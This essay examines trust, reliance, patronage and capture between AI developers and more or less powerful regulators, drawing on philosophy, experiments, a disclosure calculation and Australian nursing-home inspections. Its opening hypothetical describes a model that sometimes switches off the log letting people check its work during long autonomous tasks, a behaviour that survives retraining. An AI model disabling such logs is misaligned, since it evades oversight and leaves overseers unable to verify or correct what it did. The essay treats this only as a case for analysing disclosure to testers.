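# Trust between AI developers and regulators of unequal power

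## What trust means when one side has more power

Governments oversee advanced artificial intelligence by writing rules, testing models and penalising breaches. Much of this work involves dealing with a few companies that understand the models far better than any official does. Trust and power are mixed in these dealings, as an invented but ordinary case shows.

Suppose a company is two weeks from releasing a new model. Its engineers find that the model, when it works alone on long tasks, sometimes switches off the log that lets people check what it did. They have retrained it twice, and the behaviour is now rarer but has not gone away. A government testing body will examine the model for five days next week under an agreement with the company. The agreement does not oblige the company to mention the fault, and the testers may not find it in five days. The company's head of safety has to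 decide whether to tell them.

If she tells the officials about the fault, they may be able to help, since they have seen other companies' models and may recognise the problem. They may also press for a delay, or tell a ministry that is about to buy the model. If she keeps quiet and the fault surfaces after release, the officials and everyone who relied on their work will know that their five days were partly for show.

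The company in this story is a frontier developer, meaning it builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The officials are about to do pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines an unreleased model for dangerous abilities and for failures the developer missed or did not report.

### Trust, reliance and control

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She treated it as a three-part relation in which one party trusts another with a particular thing it cares about. She allowed that the trusted party could be a person, a firm or a nation. A company's head of safety who calls a testing body trusts it with the company's release date and reputation. The testing body's officials trust the company with public safety and their own credibility.

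Discretion is the other half of the definition. On Baier's account, trusting someone means letting them decide how to look after what they are entrusted with. In her example, a householder cannot give a plumber a list of approved methods, because a householder who could write the list would not need the plumber. Discretion has limits, and a trusted party can overstep them with the best intentions, like Baier's babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery purple. A testing body that received a warning about a safety fault and forwarded it to the tax office would be overstepping in the same way.

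Discretion also lets the trusted party pass off a bad act as an honest judgement call, which is why Baier thought the special danger of trust was harm that the truster has not yet noticed. If the company tells the testers that the logging fault is rare and unimportant in practice, they may have no way of knowing whether its engineers believe that.

Reliance is broader than trust, and means counting on someone to act in a certain way for any reason, including fear of punishment. In Baier's example, Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not let down. Shoppers who have stopped trusting a store after a poisoning may still rely on its new security guard to frighten off poisoners. An official who expects the company to report the fault only because it would otherwise be fined is relying on the company in the same way.

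Most real relations contain some of each. Baier accepted that a truster can sensibly keep trusting someone whose motives conflict, while watching more closely. But she argued that a truster who concludes that fear alone keeps the other party in line should cut that party's discretion to almost nothing. That is control, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, someone who monitors and constrains another party trusts it less, at least past a certain threshold. In her Tanner Lectures, *Trust* (1991), Baier called trust an alternative to vigilance and to the threat of sanctions, and a willingness "to delay the accounting for a while". Regulators cannot delay the accounting for long, and some philosophers conclude that the power to punish rules trust out altogether.

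Trust also differs from hope. Baier held that reasonable trust needs good grounds for confidence, or at least no good grounds for expecting harm. An official who knows nothing about a developer's record and goes along with the developer for lack of any alternative is merely hoping. What philosophers call therapeutic trust is a borderline case. For example, parents may lend a teenager the car, half expecting trouble, because being trusted may make the teenager more responsible.

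Baier's appeal to good will has drawn criticism, and it is hard to apply to organisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a rival account by Russell Hardin, in which trustworthy people look after others' interests because they want the relationship to continue. That seems closer to how a company thinks about an agency it will deal with again at the next release. The standard objection is that a party with this motive can neglect any interest the other side cannot see. This objection is serious for AI, because a developer that wants to stay on good terms has good reason to report faults the testers would find anyway, but much less reason to report those they would never find.

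For companies and agencies, it seems best to keep the structure of Baier's account but relax her requirement about motive. Trust then means accepting that another party could harm something you care about while expecting that it will not. That expectation may rest on good will, professional pride, a shared aim or a long record of honest dealing. Fear can contribute, but if the expectation rests on fear alone, the relation is reliance rather than trust.

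### Who can hurt whom

Baier described even the trust between infant and parent as a case of "mutual if unequal vulnerability", since the parent too can be hurt. Developers and governments are also vulnerable to each other, though it is often hard to say which side has more power.

A government's strength is formal power, the kind that comes with law or office. With it a regulator, or another arm of the same government, can:

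- fine a company, or refuse it a licence where the law requires one;
- ban a model from the market, or order its withdrawal;
- publish what it has found, which reaches customers, investors and courts;
- withhold public contracts, which costs the company revenue and may frighten off other buyers.

A developer's strength is its information advantage, meaning what it knows about its product that the regulator cannot easily learn without its help, together with money and mobility. It can:

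- withhold access where no law compels it, or grant access for less time, to a weaker version or with the awkward results left out;
- hire the regulator's staff, usually for more than the state can pay;
- lobby ministers and legislators over the regulator's head;
- move elsewhere, by releasing a product late or not at all in a strict country, or by shifting research abroad.

These levers rarely match up neatly. The testing body in the example may have no power to fine anyone, and the head of safety fears another office that might hear the news from it. Using a lever also has drawbacks for the side that uses it. A government that bans a leading model denies it to its own hospitals and businesses, and a developer that shuts out the testers gives legislators a reason to make testing compulsory.

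Moritz von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, argues that AI is an extreme case because the expertise needed to govern it lies almost entirely inside the firms that governments want to oversee. Regulators have smaller budgets, struggle to recruit specialists and run into intellectual property rights when they ask for details. Canada is trying to close such a gap. It recently rebranded its staff exchange scheme as the Build Canada Exchange and aims to bring 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into the public service, a modest number across so many fields. Secondments are also temporary, and von Knebel warns that borrowing expertise without building it inside the regulator may deepen dependence.

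The movement of staff from regulators to industry has a somewhat worse reputation than the evidence supports. Von Knebel reports studies in which firms preferred to hire officials who had been tougher than average, which would reward competence. But there is also evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became friendlier to industry during their last year in office.

### The authority gradient

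Differences in power affect what people say to each other well before anyone imposes a fine. The difference in standing between two parties is called the authority gradient, and it affects whether the lower one speaks up and whether the higher one listens. The idea comes from aviation, where, according to *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*, observers saw that differences in seniority interfered with communication between pilots and co-pilots. Medicine later adopted it.

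The best-known case is the Tenerife disaster of 1977, in which a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing on the same runway, and 583 people died. *Crew resource management in the ICU* lists among the causes unclear radio communication and a steep authority gradient in the KLM cockpit, which kept the crew from challenging the captain's decision. According to *The Tenerife moment in health professions' education*, the first officer was unsure that they had clearance, and the flight engineer raised a question and then dropped it. In 1979 a workshop sponsored by NASA developed crew resource management, a form of training in which safety is everyone's responsibility, whatever their rank.

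Speaking up achieves little unless the other party acts on it. *Safety Listening in High-Risk Situations*, a study of how flight crews respond to warnings, includes a near miss at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 2018. A controller saw two aircraft on a collision course and told one to turn right and the other left. Both crews turned at once and repeated their instructions back, so the controller knew they had understood.

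Either the developer or the regulator can have more power, and which one does can change within a single meeting. A company engineer may keep a doubt to herself because the regulator works for a government that can punish her employer. A junior official may keep quiet about an odd test result because he is talking to the people who built the model. The comparison with the cockpit is limited, because a captain and a co-pilot share the risk of a crash, while a developer can benefit for some time from a release that makes the regulator look foolish.

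### Patronage, respect and capture

Patronage between unequal parties can last with very little trust. In *Patron-Client Politics and Political Change in Southeast Asia* (1972), the political scientist James Scott described patronage as a largely instrumental friendship between two people of different status. The patron uses influence and resources to protect or benefit the client, who repays with general support and personal services. In *Social Theory and the Sociology of Clientelism* (2025), the sociologist Simeon Newman reduces the many later definitions to informality, exchange and hierarchy, and notes that scholars have found such ties between groups and between states as well as between individuals.

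Informality is the main sign of patronage. A minister who quietly gets an investigation dropped for a company that has praised the government's programme is acting as a patron, but a licence that any company can obtain on published terms is not patronage.

In most theories, the patron starts the exchange with a gift. Newman thinks the client often starts it, by "soliciting subordination". The client offers support on the ground that the patron plans to do something for the client, when the patron had no such plan. For example, a developer might praise a government's AI strategy as a promise of light regulation before anyone has promised that. Newman also holds that clients who make such offers misjudge their own interests, even when they act rationally. That is harder to believe of a company with lawyers and lobbyists than of the poor voters and peasants in much of the literature he draws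 on.

Respect differs from trust, and the word covers two attitudes that the philosopher Stephen Darwall separated in 1977. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Respect* (2003) summarizes recognition respect as giving proper weight, when deciding how to act, to some fact about the other party, such as that they are a person or hold a certain office. Everyone is due its basic form. Appraisal respect means thinking well of someone's character or conduct, and people can earn or lose it by degrees. An official can have a low opinion of a company's record and still owe its staff a hearing before a decision and reasons after it. If the head of safety reports the logging fault, she gives the official grounds for a higher opinion.

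Roberto Mordacci's *A Short History and Theory of Respect* divides respect into hierarchical and egalitarian kinds. He argues that the hierarchical kind is more fundamental and that the egalitarian kind owes most to the Enlightenment and Kant. The division matters here because a powerful party that asks for respect may want only deference. Mutual respect, in the egalitarian sense, requires each side to recognize that it owes the other reasons, a hearing and honest dealing, however unequal their power. Politeness is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who despises adults but is polite to a friend's parents to get the car.

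Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates instead of the public's. Von Knebel distinguishes capture through material rewards, such as donations and jobs, from capture through culture, where officials identify with people in the industry or defer to their status. A firm can also capture a regulator through information, by overwhelming it with complex material or supplying only favorable evidence. His example from AI is the European Union's High-Level Expert Group, whose ethics guidelines won international praise. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and the group removed its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens after industry representatives asked for a "positive vision". The group was clearly imbalanced, but whether this was capture or ordinary compromise is open to argument.

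From outside, capture and trust can look much the same, with cordial meetings, few penalties and a good deal left to the company's judgement. Baier warned that exploitation may go unnoticed for a long time when it is "bland and friendly". Telling them apart takes facts about a particular relation, and four questions bring out most of the ones that matter:

1. Who could hurt whom? The answer covers the levers each side really had, including those held by other parts of the same government.
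2. What did each side disclose? This applies to officials as well as companies, since a developer also needs to know what the testers found and whom they told.
3. What held the relation together? It may have been trust, fear of penalties, patronage, mutual respect or a shared technical interest, and usually it was more than one of these.
4. What happened when it was tested? A relation can run smoothly for years because nobody has had bad news to deliver. The head of safety's decision is a test of this kind, and so is what the officials do in the week after she calls.

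## Whether trust can exist between unequals

If the head of safety calls the testing body, she exposes her company to officials who work for a far more powerful organisation. The officials depend on a company that knows far more than they do. Some theorists think that real trust cannot grow in these circumstances, or would be foolish if it did. Others think that trust can survive large differences in power under certain conditions. The two groups disagree mostly about what gives the stronger side a reason to behave well.

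### The case against

Russell Hardin's account of trust illustrates the difficulty of trust between unequals, because it holds that trustworthy people look after others' interests in order to keep the relationship going. In a passage of *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that InterPARES Trust quotes in its list of definitions, he calls this "encapsulated interest" because the truster's interests become part of the other party's own.

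On this view, the company trusts the testing body if it believes the body will want its reports next year and so has its own reason to handle this year's report fairly. That belief is sound only if the body needs the company. A body that deals with four frontier developers needs each of them, but one that deals with two hundred small companies can treat several badly with little harm to itself, so a small company that reports a fault has weaker grounds for expecting care. Likewise, a developer with a worldwide market may have little reason to look after the interests of a regulator in a small country.

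In *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2004) draws on Hardin's account and argues that power and trust should be kept distinct. He borrows Hardin's example of someone holding a gun to another person's head. The gunman is almost certain what the victim will do, so trust is irrelevant. A regulator that could read every log and halt any model at will would likewise not need to trust developers, but real regulators have nowhere near that much access or control.

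Farrell (2007) argued in the blog post *Trust and interests* that powerful people mostly have little interest in being trustworthy towards weaker ones unless somebody outside the relationship can penalise them. Some may be trustworthy anyway, he wrote, but "you wouldn't want to count on it". He was responding to pundits who wanted Americans to have more faith in their leaders, and he called the advice to trust people who lack a self-interested reason to deserve it naive at best.

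Robert Putnam's *Social Capital and Institutional Success* (1993), a chapter of his study of regional government in Italy, reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of social networks. Putnam distinguishes horizontal networks, which join people of similar status and power, from vertical ones, which join unequal people in hierarchy and dependence. He argues that a vertical network "cannot sustain social trust and cooperation", however dense it is, and gives two reasons:

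- Information travels less reliably up a hierarchy, partly because subordinates hold it back as a hedge against exploitation.
- Subordinates seldom impose sanctions on superiors, and superiors are less likely to give way when they do. Putnam thinks that only a bold or foolhardy subordinate without ties to peers would try.

The head of safety who keeps the logging fault to herself is hedging in this way. If the officials misuse what she does tell them, her company may have no practical way to penalize them.

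Putnam's evidence concerns whole regions and their choirs, sports clubs, parties and churches. He found that regions with more horizontal associations had better government, but this doesn't show what happens between an agency and a company. He also grants that almost all real networks mix the vertical and the horizontal. He lists conditions under which game theorists expect cooperation even among self-interested parties: they meet repeatedly, there are few of them, each knows a good deal about the others' past conduct, and none of them discounts the future too heavily. Oversight of frontier AI meets the first two conditions fairly well, because a handful of developers come back with every major release, but it meets the other two less reliably.

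Putnam's chapter also explains why early distrust is hard to correct. He cites the argument that deep distrust keeps people from the experiments that might disprove it, or leads them to behave in ways that confirm it. For example, a company that never reports a fault will never find out how officials would have treated the report.

### Mutual vulnerability and openness

Farrell's objection has most force where the stronger side does not need the weaker. Baier replies that this is rarer than it looks. Even a parent is vulnerable to an infant, she says, and the child's power, insignificant at first, keeps growing. Part of that power comes from the parent's trust in the child. She also notes that the rulers in Plato's *Republic* presumably trust their underlings not to poison their wine or burn their libraries.

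Trust also changes who has power over whom, so on Baier's account one has to compare the parties' positions with and without it. When the company reports the logging fault, the officials gain power over the company. The company also gains power over the officials, because they would share the blame for any harm if they knew of the fault and did nothing. Disclosure can therefore reduce an inequality as well as expose one side to it.

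Mutual vulnerability is not enough to make a trust relation morally decent, since a kidnapper and a hostage can also hurt each other. Baier therefore proposed the expressibility test, in which each side asks whether the relation would survive if both knew what the other was relying on. They need not state their reasons, but must be able to. *Toward a Critical Theory of Trust* (Rainer Forst, *Political Theory*, 2026) quotes Baier's condition that the relation should not depend on "successful threats held over the trusted", nor on the trusted party's success in covering up breaches.

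If the company relies on the testing body's need for future reports, the relation passes the test on that point, because the company could say so openly and nothing would change. If the company relies on the lead tester's hope of getting a job there, the relation fails, because disclosure would force the testing body to remove the tester and reopen the work. The relation also fails if officials promise confidentiality while secretly passing everything to a ministry. The test identifies several kinds of capture and deceit that look like cordial cooperation from outside.

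It is less good at detecting an arrangement that suits both parties at other people's expense. A company and a regulator might each be entirely open about wanting a quick approval and little trouble. Forst makes this criticism, and distinguishes trust that the parties can justify to each other from trust that they could justify to everyone concerned. A Mafia boss and his men may have reasons that satisfy both sides, and Forst still calls their relation trust, though only partly justified. He draws on the political theorist Mark Warren, whose "publicity test" requires that the relation could be justified to everyone affected by its side effects. For AI, that would include the public that uses the model but has no part in the arrangement.

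### Trust that comes out of conflict

Forst argues that trust matters where there is a real risk of disappointment, and that it can develop between opponents while they are still opposed. He mainly objects to the idea that trust grows best in close, homogeneous communities with little conflict. In his view, people who know each other well need less trust because they can predict and partly control each other's actions.

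He argues that this happens when the parties learn to separate their interests. They keep fighting over some and may lose, but they discover that a deeper interest, such as a fair hearing, is safe. Each side must come to see that the other is not trying to dominate it and will keep giving it reasons. Institutions help by giving each party a secure standing and a voice, as courts and elections do for citizens who would otherwise have little cause to trust the winners.

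Suppose a developer and a regulator disagree about whether a fault justifies a month's delay. The regulator hears the company's engineers, publishes its reasons, admits an error in its first analysis and still orders the delay. The company has lost the dispute, but it now has evidence of how the regulator behaves when it can overrule the company, which several years of friendly meetings might not have provided.

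Forst's account requires the stronger party to accept that it owes the weaker party reasons. He concedes something to Putnam when he says that justified democratic trust cannot develop where people treat others as mere instruments. Where trust between unequals develops through conflict, it is often because an appeal court, a legislature or an independent press allows the weaker side to impose consequences on the stronger. The two sides remain unequal, but less so in the respect that matters most for trust.

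Forst also holds that sanctions can be compatible with trust, which helps in applying his account to regulators. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and the legal theorist Klaus Günther, he distinguishes the main motive in a relation from background motives. Two business partners may deal honestly because each values honesty, while both know that a court would enforce the contract, which makes it safer to trust. If fear of the court becomes the main reason for honest dealing, trust dwindles and the relation turns into control.

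### Acting as if one trusted

A more modest reply is that unequal parties can have many of the benefits of trust without trusting. MacKenzie and Moore (2024), in *As-if trust*, describe a man whose roof is leaking. The only emergency roofers he can find have mixed reviews and want thousands of pounds in advance. He has no good grounds for trusting them, but he pays because he has no better option. MacKenzie and Moore call this as-if trust, a conscious decision to behave as a trusting person would. All trust carries risk, but as-if trust carries a "surplus" risk because the grounds for confidence are missing.

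People may do this because they have few options, like Albert, or want to protect a relationship. They may also hope that treating the other party as trustworthy will make it behave well, if only to keep its reputation. MacKenzie and Moore accept Hardin's view that nobody can decide to believe something, but people can decide how to act.

MacKenzie and Moore's best political example is South Africa. In 1985 Nelson Mandela began "talks about talks" with officials of the apartheid government. He kept them secret because he knew that his party would not accept talks without preconditions and that demanding preconditions would lead nowhere. The negotiations that followed succeeded, although Mandela and F. W. de Klerk, who became president after the secret talks began, had little personal trust in each other. MacKenzie and Moore also give a case that failed. Yitzhak Rabin and Yasser Arafat shook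 hands in 1993 without trusting each other, the conflict went on, and an Israeli opponent of any settlement murdered Rabin.

MacKenzie and Moore claim that as-if trust allows checking and real trust does not. Someone who trusts a cashier does not count the change. On their reading, when Ronald Reagan quoted his favourite Russian proverb, "trust but verify", he was openly admitting that he would act as if he trusted the Soviet Union while still checking.

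Checking probably doesn't always show a lack of trust. If it did, no competent regulator would ever have trusted a company. Baier allowed that a truster could watch more closely and go on trusting, and it seems possible to inspect a company's records each year while fully expecting to find them in order. Watchful trust, which includes continued checking, is a more useful idea for oversight than good-faith trust, which goes without checks. Still, MacKenzie and Moore are right that an outsider often cannot tell watchful trust from as-if trust, since the conduct is the same.

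When something goes wrong, a party that trusted tends to feel betrayed, while a party that acted as if it trusted because it had no choice is more likely to resent its circumstances. As-if trust may survive a disappointment better, because the party expected that one might happen. MacKenzie and Moore add that the surplus risk usually falls more heavily on the weaker side, which has fewer alternatives and recovers less easily from a mistake. That side may feel "a resentful dependence" even when the gamble succeeds. A small AI company could cooperate this way for years, sharing its test results because no ministry will buy from it otherwise.

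### What patronage offers in place of trust

A weak party that sees no reason to trust an institution can look for a protector instead. Patronage offers quick, personal help and does not require believing that the institution is fair. This helps explain Simeon Newman's observation that clients often ask to be subordinated. A developer that fears an agency might open an office in a minister's region or lend engineers to the minister's favourite project, offering loyalty in the hope that the minister will feel bound to keep the agency at a distance. Depending on one powerful person may seem safer than being exposed to several offices that could each do harm.

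Patronage creates obligations on both sides, and the anthropologist Julian Pitt-Rivers, whom Putnam quotes, called it "lopsided friendship". Putnam thinks it is a poor basis for cooperation. The patron is tempted to exploit the client, the client is tempted to shirk, and neither has much protection against the other. Clients of the same patron also have no ties to one another. If the minister turns on one developer, the others have little reason to defend it because they have been competing for the same favour.

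James Scott describes patronage as an instrumental friendship between two people, so it does not pass to the next person who holds the office. A new minister has received no favours and owes none, and may even gain by showing independence from a predecessor's friends. Because the terms are informal, the client also cannot show a successor what the earlier minister agreed to, or enforce the agreement in court.

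Trust in an office works differently. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness*, a 2019 paper in political theory, argues that trusting people to do something means taking them to be committed to doing it and relying on them to follow through, however they feel about whoever is trusting them. These commitments can come from explicit pledges or from the roles people hold. If the testing body has a published rule against passing reports to procurement officials, the rule commits whoever runs the body next year. A successor could repeal it, but only in public, which would give the company some warning.

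### What the weaker side does in experiments

The theorists mostly argue about when the weaker side has good reason to trust. *Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange* (Schilke, Reimann and Cook, 2015) reports four experiments on how people in weak positions actually behave. People with less power trusted their partners more than people with more power did. Rational-actor models predict the opposite. On their account, which is close to Farrell's argument, people with little power should trust a stronger partner less because they see that it has other options and cares less about them.

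Reimann and Schilke (2015), in *How Power Affects Our Faith in Others*, describe the designs. In each of them, participants had more power when they depended less on the other party:

| Study | Task | What gave a participant power | How the researchers measured trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negotiating over a consignment of mobile phones | A good fallback buyer if the talks failed | Answers on a survey scale |
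| 2 | Keeping a sum of money or investing it in a partner, which tripled it; the partner could then return some or none | The option of switching partners | The amount sent |
| 3 and 4 | Playing a typist who deals with a new client | How badly the typist needed work, and how much the client depended on the typist | Whether the typist gave the client a free sample |

In four studies by Schilke and colleagues, participants with more power trusted significantly less. The fourth study also asked what participants believed about a client. According to the Eller College of Management's *More Power Means Less Trust* (2015), belief in the client's benevolence accounted for the difference, while beliefs about ability and integrity had no significant effect. Schilke and colleagues attribute this to motivated cognition, in which people reach the conclusions they want to reach. Depending on someone who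 may be hostile is unpleasant, so people with less power hope that those they depend on are kind, and come to believe it.

Taken at face value, this shows that trust between unequals exists and that the weaker party trusts more. It gives little reason to think that trust is justified, because the trust came from hope, which Baier distinguished from trust for good reason. A developer that convinces itself of an agency's good will because the alternative is frightening is easy to exploit, and so is an under-resourced agency that convinces itself of a developer's.

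The finding may also be fragile. The supplement to *Relative Power and Interpersonal Trust*, a later set of experiments, reports a close replication of the 2015 investment game with about 50 observations per condition. It found no significant difference between participants with high and low power (p = 0.27), and the small difference it did find was in the opposite direction from the 2015 result. The replication may have been too small, or may have felt less real to participants than the original game. A published comment on the 2015 paper also objects that people who can switch partners do not need to trust, so the game may measure how much people depend on trust more than how much they trust.

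The later experiments included pairs of equal power, which the original game lacked. In 13 of the 16 supplementary studies, participants with low power trusted significantly less than participants with equal power. Those with high power usually trusted less than equals too. In one study, participants played a supervisor, a colleague of equal rank or a subordinate in a trust game, and both supervisors and subordinates trusted less than colleagues. This seems to be partly because inequality makes people expect a conflict of interest. In one of the main studies, perceived conflict of interest accounted for about 45 per cent of the gap in trust between low-power participants and equals, and about 29 per cent of the gap between high-power participants and equals.

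Another of these results fits poorly with Hardin's view that trust rests on the other side's wish to continue the relationship. If he is right, expecting to meet again should soften the effect of unequal power. In one preregistered study, some participants were told to expect further dealings with their counterpart and others were told not to, but this made no significant difference to the effect of power (p = 0.17).

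It seems that inequality usually lowers trust without removing it, and that weak parties sometimes make up for this by wishful thinking. The experiments used individuals in brief encounters, often with imagined stakes. A company that takes legal advice before each disclosure may be less prone to wishful thinking, while a head of safety deciding on her own whether to call the regulator may be more prone to it.

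### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how fear, fairness and trust combine in her decision. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

Let q be the chance that officials use the report unfairly, for example by leaking it. If they treat the company fairly, it gains b, say through help with the fault. If they treat it unfairly, it loses L. On average, disclosure is therefore worth (1−q)b − qL. If the company conceals the fault, there is a chance d that inspectors find out and impose a fine F, so concealment is worth −dF on average. The company does better by disclosing when

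(1−q)b − qL > −dF,

which rearranges to q < (b + dF)/(b + L).

Take b = 2 and L = 8. Without inspection, dF is zero and the company discloses only if q is below 0.2, so it must be at least 80 per cent sure of fair treatment. Now add inspectors who find concealed faults 30 per cent of the time and a fine of 10. The threshold rises to (2 + 3)/(2 + 8), or 0.5. Other changes move it too:

| Situation | Discloses if q is below |
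|---|---|
| No inspection | 0.2 |
| Inspection, with d = 0.3 and F = 10 | 0.5 |
| Same fine, but a fault that inspectors would find only 5 per cent of the time | 0.25 |
| No inspection, but safeguards cut the loss from unfair use from 8 to 2 | 0.5 |
| Same fine, with inspectors who find 80 per cent of concealed faults | 1.0 |

In this example, limiting the damage an unfair official can do has the same effect as the whole system of inspection and fines. A rule that keeps reports away from procurement offices might prevent some of that damage, and would cost much less than inspectors. Inspection also helps least with well-hidden faults, the ones regulators most need to hear about. In the last row, which is close to Farrell's gunman example, the company discloses however badly it expects to be treated, so the regulator's fairness no longer affects its decision.

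The regulator has a temptation of its own. Leaking a report might win it a headline or please a minister, a one-off gain of G. If it does so, suppose the company never reports again. Let V be the value of the reports that the regulator would otherwise receive in each later period, and δ the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to each period compared with the one before. The future reports are then worth δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δV/(1−δ). The regulator keeps faith when

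δV/(1−δ) > G.

With V = 1, the left side is 9 if δ is 0.9 and only 1 if δ is 0.5. The patient regulator would resist a temptation worth 3, but the impatient one would give in. An official who expects to leave within the year, or an agency that the next government may close, has good reason to give the future less weight.

Inspection makes the company readier to disclose, but it also makes voluntary reports less valuable to the regulator. If inspectors would find 30 per cent of the faults anyway, V falls from 1 to 0.7, and what the patient regulator stands to lose by breaking its word falls from 9 to 6.3. That is still ample, but with strong enough inspection the regulator would have little to lose. Contact among companies gives the regulator more reason to keep its word. If five developers would all stop reporting after one leak, even the impatient regulator stands to lose 5, which outweighs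 a temptation of 3. This is Putnam's point about horizontal ties, though the same ties could help the companies resist regulation they ought to accept.

### Whether the inspected developer trusts

Suppose two companies both disclose under inspection, but one puts the chance of unfair treatment at 0.1 and the other at 0.4. The first would report even without inspectors. It accepts that officials could harm it but expects that they will not, so it trusts them, and the fine stays in the background, as Forst describes. The second does not trust the officials. It reports because concealment looks worse and would stop if the government cut the inspection budget, so the officials can rely on it but cannot trust it.

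Regulators cannot observe q directly, and it may change with how they use their power. *Tax authorities' interaction with taxpayers*, a theoretical paper on tax compliance, proposes that coercive power and implicit trust weaken each other, while legitimate power and reason-based trust strengthen each other. *Authorities' Coercive and Legitimate Power*, a companion study, defines implicit trust as an automatic response that comes from good past experience or a shared identity, and reason-based trust as a deliberate judgement about the other party's intentions and circumstances. On this view, strict controls and fines make people calculate instead of trusting automatically. If that carries over to AI, a hostile inspection regime could raise both the threshold for disclosure and the developer's estimate of q, and the two effects might cancel out. An inspector who explains decisions and corrects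 errors could raise the threshold without raising that estimate.

The calculation leaves out users, who also decide whom to trust. *Trust AI Regulation?*, a 2024 paper by Zainab Alalawi and colleagues, includes them in an evolutionary game, a model in which strategies spread because players copy those who do better. Users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers decide whether to build it safely, and regulators decide whether to do their job properly, which costs them something. In the model, safe development and user trust depend on regulators having an incentive to regulate well. Governments can provide this incentive by rewarding good regulators, which produces some safe development if the technology is not too risky for users. Users can also provide it by trusting AI only where regulation is effective, which works if regulation is not too expensive.

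The regulator in the evolutionary model is tempted to be lazy, while the one in the disclosure example is tempted to abuse what it learns. Alalawi and colleagues can show how a whole population of developers might drift towards or away from safety, which a calculation about one company cannot. But their developers choose only whether to build safely. They never have to decide whether to report a hidden fault, and they cannot hire away the regulator's staff or appeal to a minister. The model also relies on the strong assumption that users can tell good regulation from bad, when even experts find it hard to judge the testing of an AI model.

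Neither approach explains where a company's estimate of q comes from. The disclosure example assumes a value for q, but much of the estimate probably depends on how individual officials behave on each visit. Field evidence on this comes from Australian nursing homes, where some inspectors showed trust in the people they inspected and others did not.

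## Australian nursing homes: inspectors who showed trust

In 1987 the Australian federal government moved to take over the inspection of nursing homes from the states. It replaced the old rules about a home's inputs with 31 standards for residents' outcomes, such as good health care, privacy, freedom of choice and safety. The criminologist John Braithwaite and his colleague Toni Makkai, both at the Australian National University, spent years studying the new system with a larger team. Among other things, they wanted to know whether an inspector who shows trust gets better care for residents or gets cheated.

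### What inspectors could see for themselves

The government held most of the power in this relationship. The homes were small organisations, each run by a director of nursing, and public money paid for much of their work. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) lists the federal penalties of the time. The government could stop funding new residents, withhold the yearly increase that covered inflation, or cut off a home's funding altogether. A state could also prosecute the owner, with a fine of $2,000, or take away the home's licence.

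The homes had little of the information advantage that AI developers have. A team of at least two inspectors, including a trained nurse, spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home and rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. The team then went through the ratings with the staff and discussed a plan for fixing problems. If the staff disputed a rating, the inspectors sometimes came back to gather more information. The home got the final report within ten days and had six weeks to object.

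The ratings were unusually reliable. When independent inspectors rated the same 50 homes, the reliability of the total score was between 0.93 and 0.96, where 1 means perfect agreement. The directors mostly accepted the results, and 42 per cent agreed with the inspectors on all 31 standards.

Bad care is also hard to hide from someone inside the building. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007), a book on inspection in the United States, England and Australia, describes homes that smelled constantly of human waste and residents whom staff had tied into wheelchairs. Some staff said that residents had arrived with their pressure sores, but hospital admission records showed otherwise. An inspector who doubted a manager's account could go and look, or check it against records kept by someone else.

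### Homes whose managers felt trusted

In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1994) used inspection data on 410 homes and interviews with their directors to test whether trust invites abuse. Compliance improved after inspections in which managers believed that the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Braithwaite and Makkai conclude that trust builds goodwill and that managers who feel trusted come to share the regulator's aims.

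Accounts of the study give different dates for the inspections. One summary of *Trust and Compliance* gives 1987, the year of the federal takeover. *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) dates the inspections of the same 410 homes to between 1988 and 1990. The later dates are almost certainly right, since the first round took about two years and could not have started before the new standards existed. Inspectors returned to 341 of the homes, mostly 18 to 20 months after the first visit, so the second round must have run into the early 1990s.

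The inspectors may have trusted the homes that deserved it. Braithwaite and Makkai found that inspectors acted more distrustfully, and intervened more, where a home seemed at risk of sliding into poor care. A home that was about to get worse may therefore have attracted a suspicious inspector, and its decline would look like an effect of the suspicion. Comparing each home with its own earlier score solves part of this problem, but it can't account for warning signs that an experienced nurse noticed and the 31 ratings didn't capture. A randomised trial could have settled the matter, but the team was unable to run one.

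The result also concerns what managers believed inspectors thought of them, which may differ from what the inspectors really thought. This matters less to a regulator than it might seem, because the manager's belief is what affects the manager's conduct. An inspector who privately had doubts about a manager, but checked them courteously and fairly, could therefore have had the same effect as one who had no doubts.

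### Fairness, disapproval and openness

The team used the same homes to test several related ideas, and the results complicate the claim that trust works. Makkai and Braithwaite's 1996 paper is about procedural justice, the theory that people obey rules more readily when they think the process is fair, whether or not they like the outcome. Inspectors visited 341 homes twice, and in 103 of them the director had changed between visits. The main analysis covers 192 homes, although the paper is often described as a study of 341 chief executives.

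Makkai and Braithwaite measured six aspects of fairness: consistency between homes, accuracy, the chance to get mistakes corrected, impartiality, respect for rights, and control (having a say in the process). They combined all of these except accuracy into one score, which correlated fairly strongly with directors' satisfaction with the inspection system (0.54). The ratings homes had received at the first inspection did not correlate with satisfaction (0.01). But the combined score did not predict whether a home improved. Directors can think highly of their inspectors and run homes that get no better, which is a reason not to treat cordial relations between a regulator and a firm as evidence of safety.

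Taken separately, only control predicted improvement. Homes did better when directors felt that inspectors had given them a chance to put their point of view and had taken notice of it. Makkai and Braithwaite acknowledge that directors with more influence may instead have talked their ratings up. They think this is unlikely because agreement between independent inspectors was high. I think that is a reasonable reply for these homes, but it depends entirely on how measurable the standards were.

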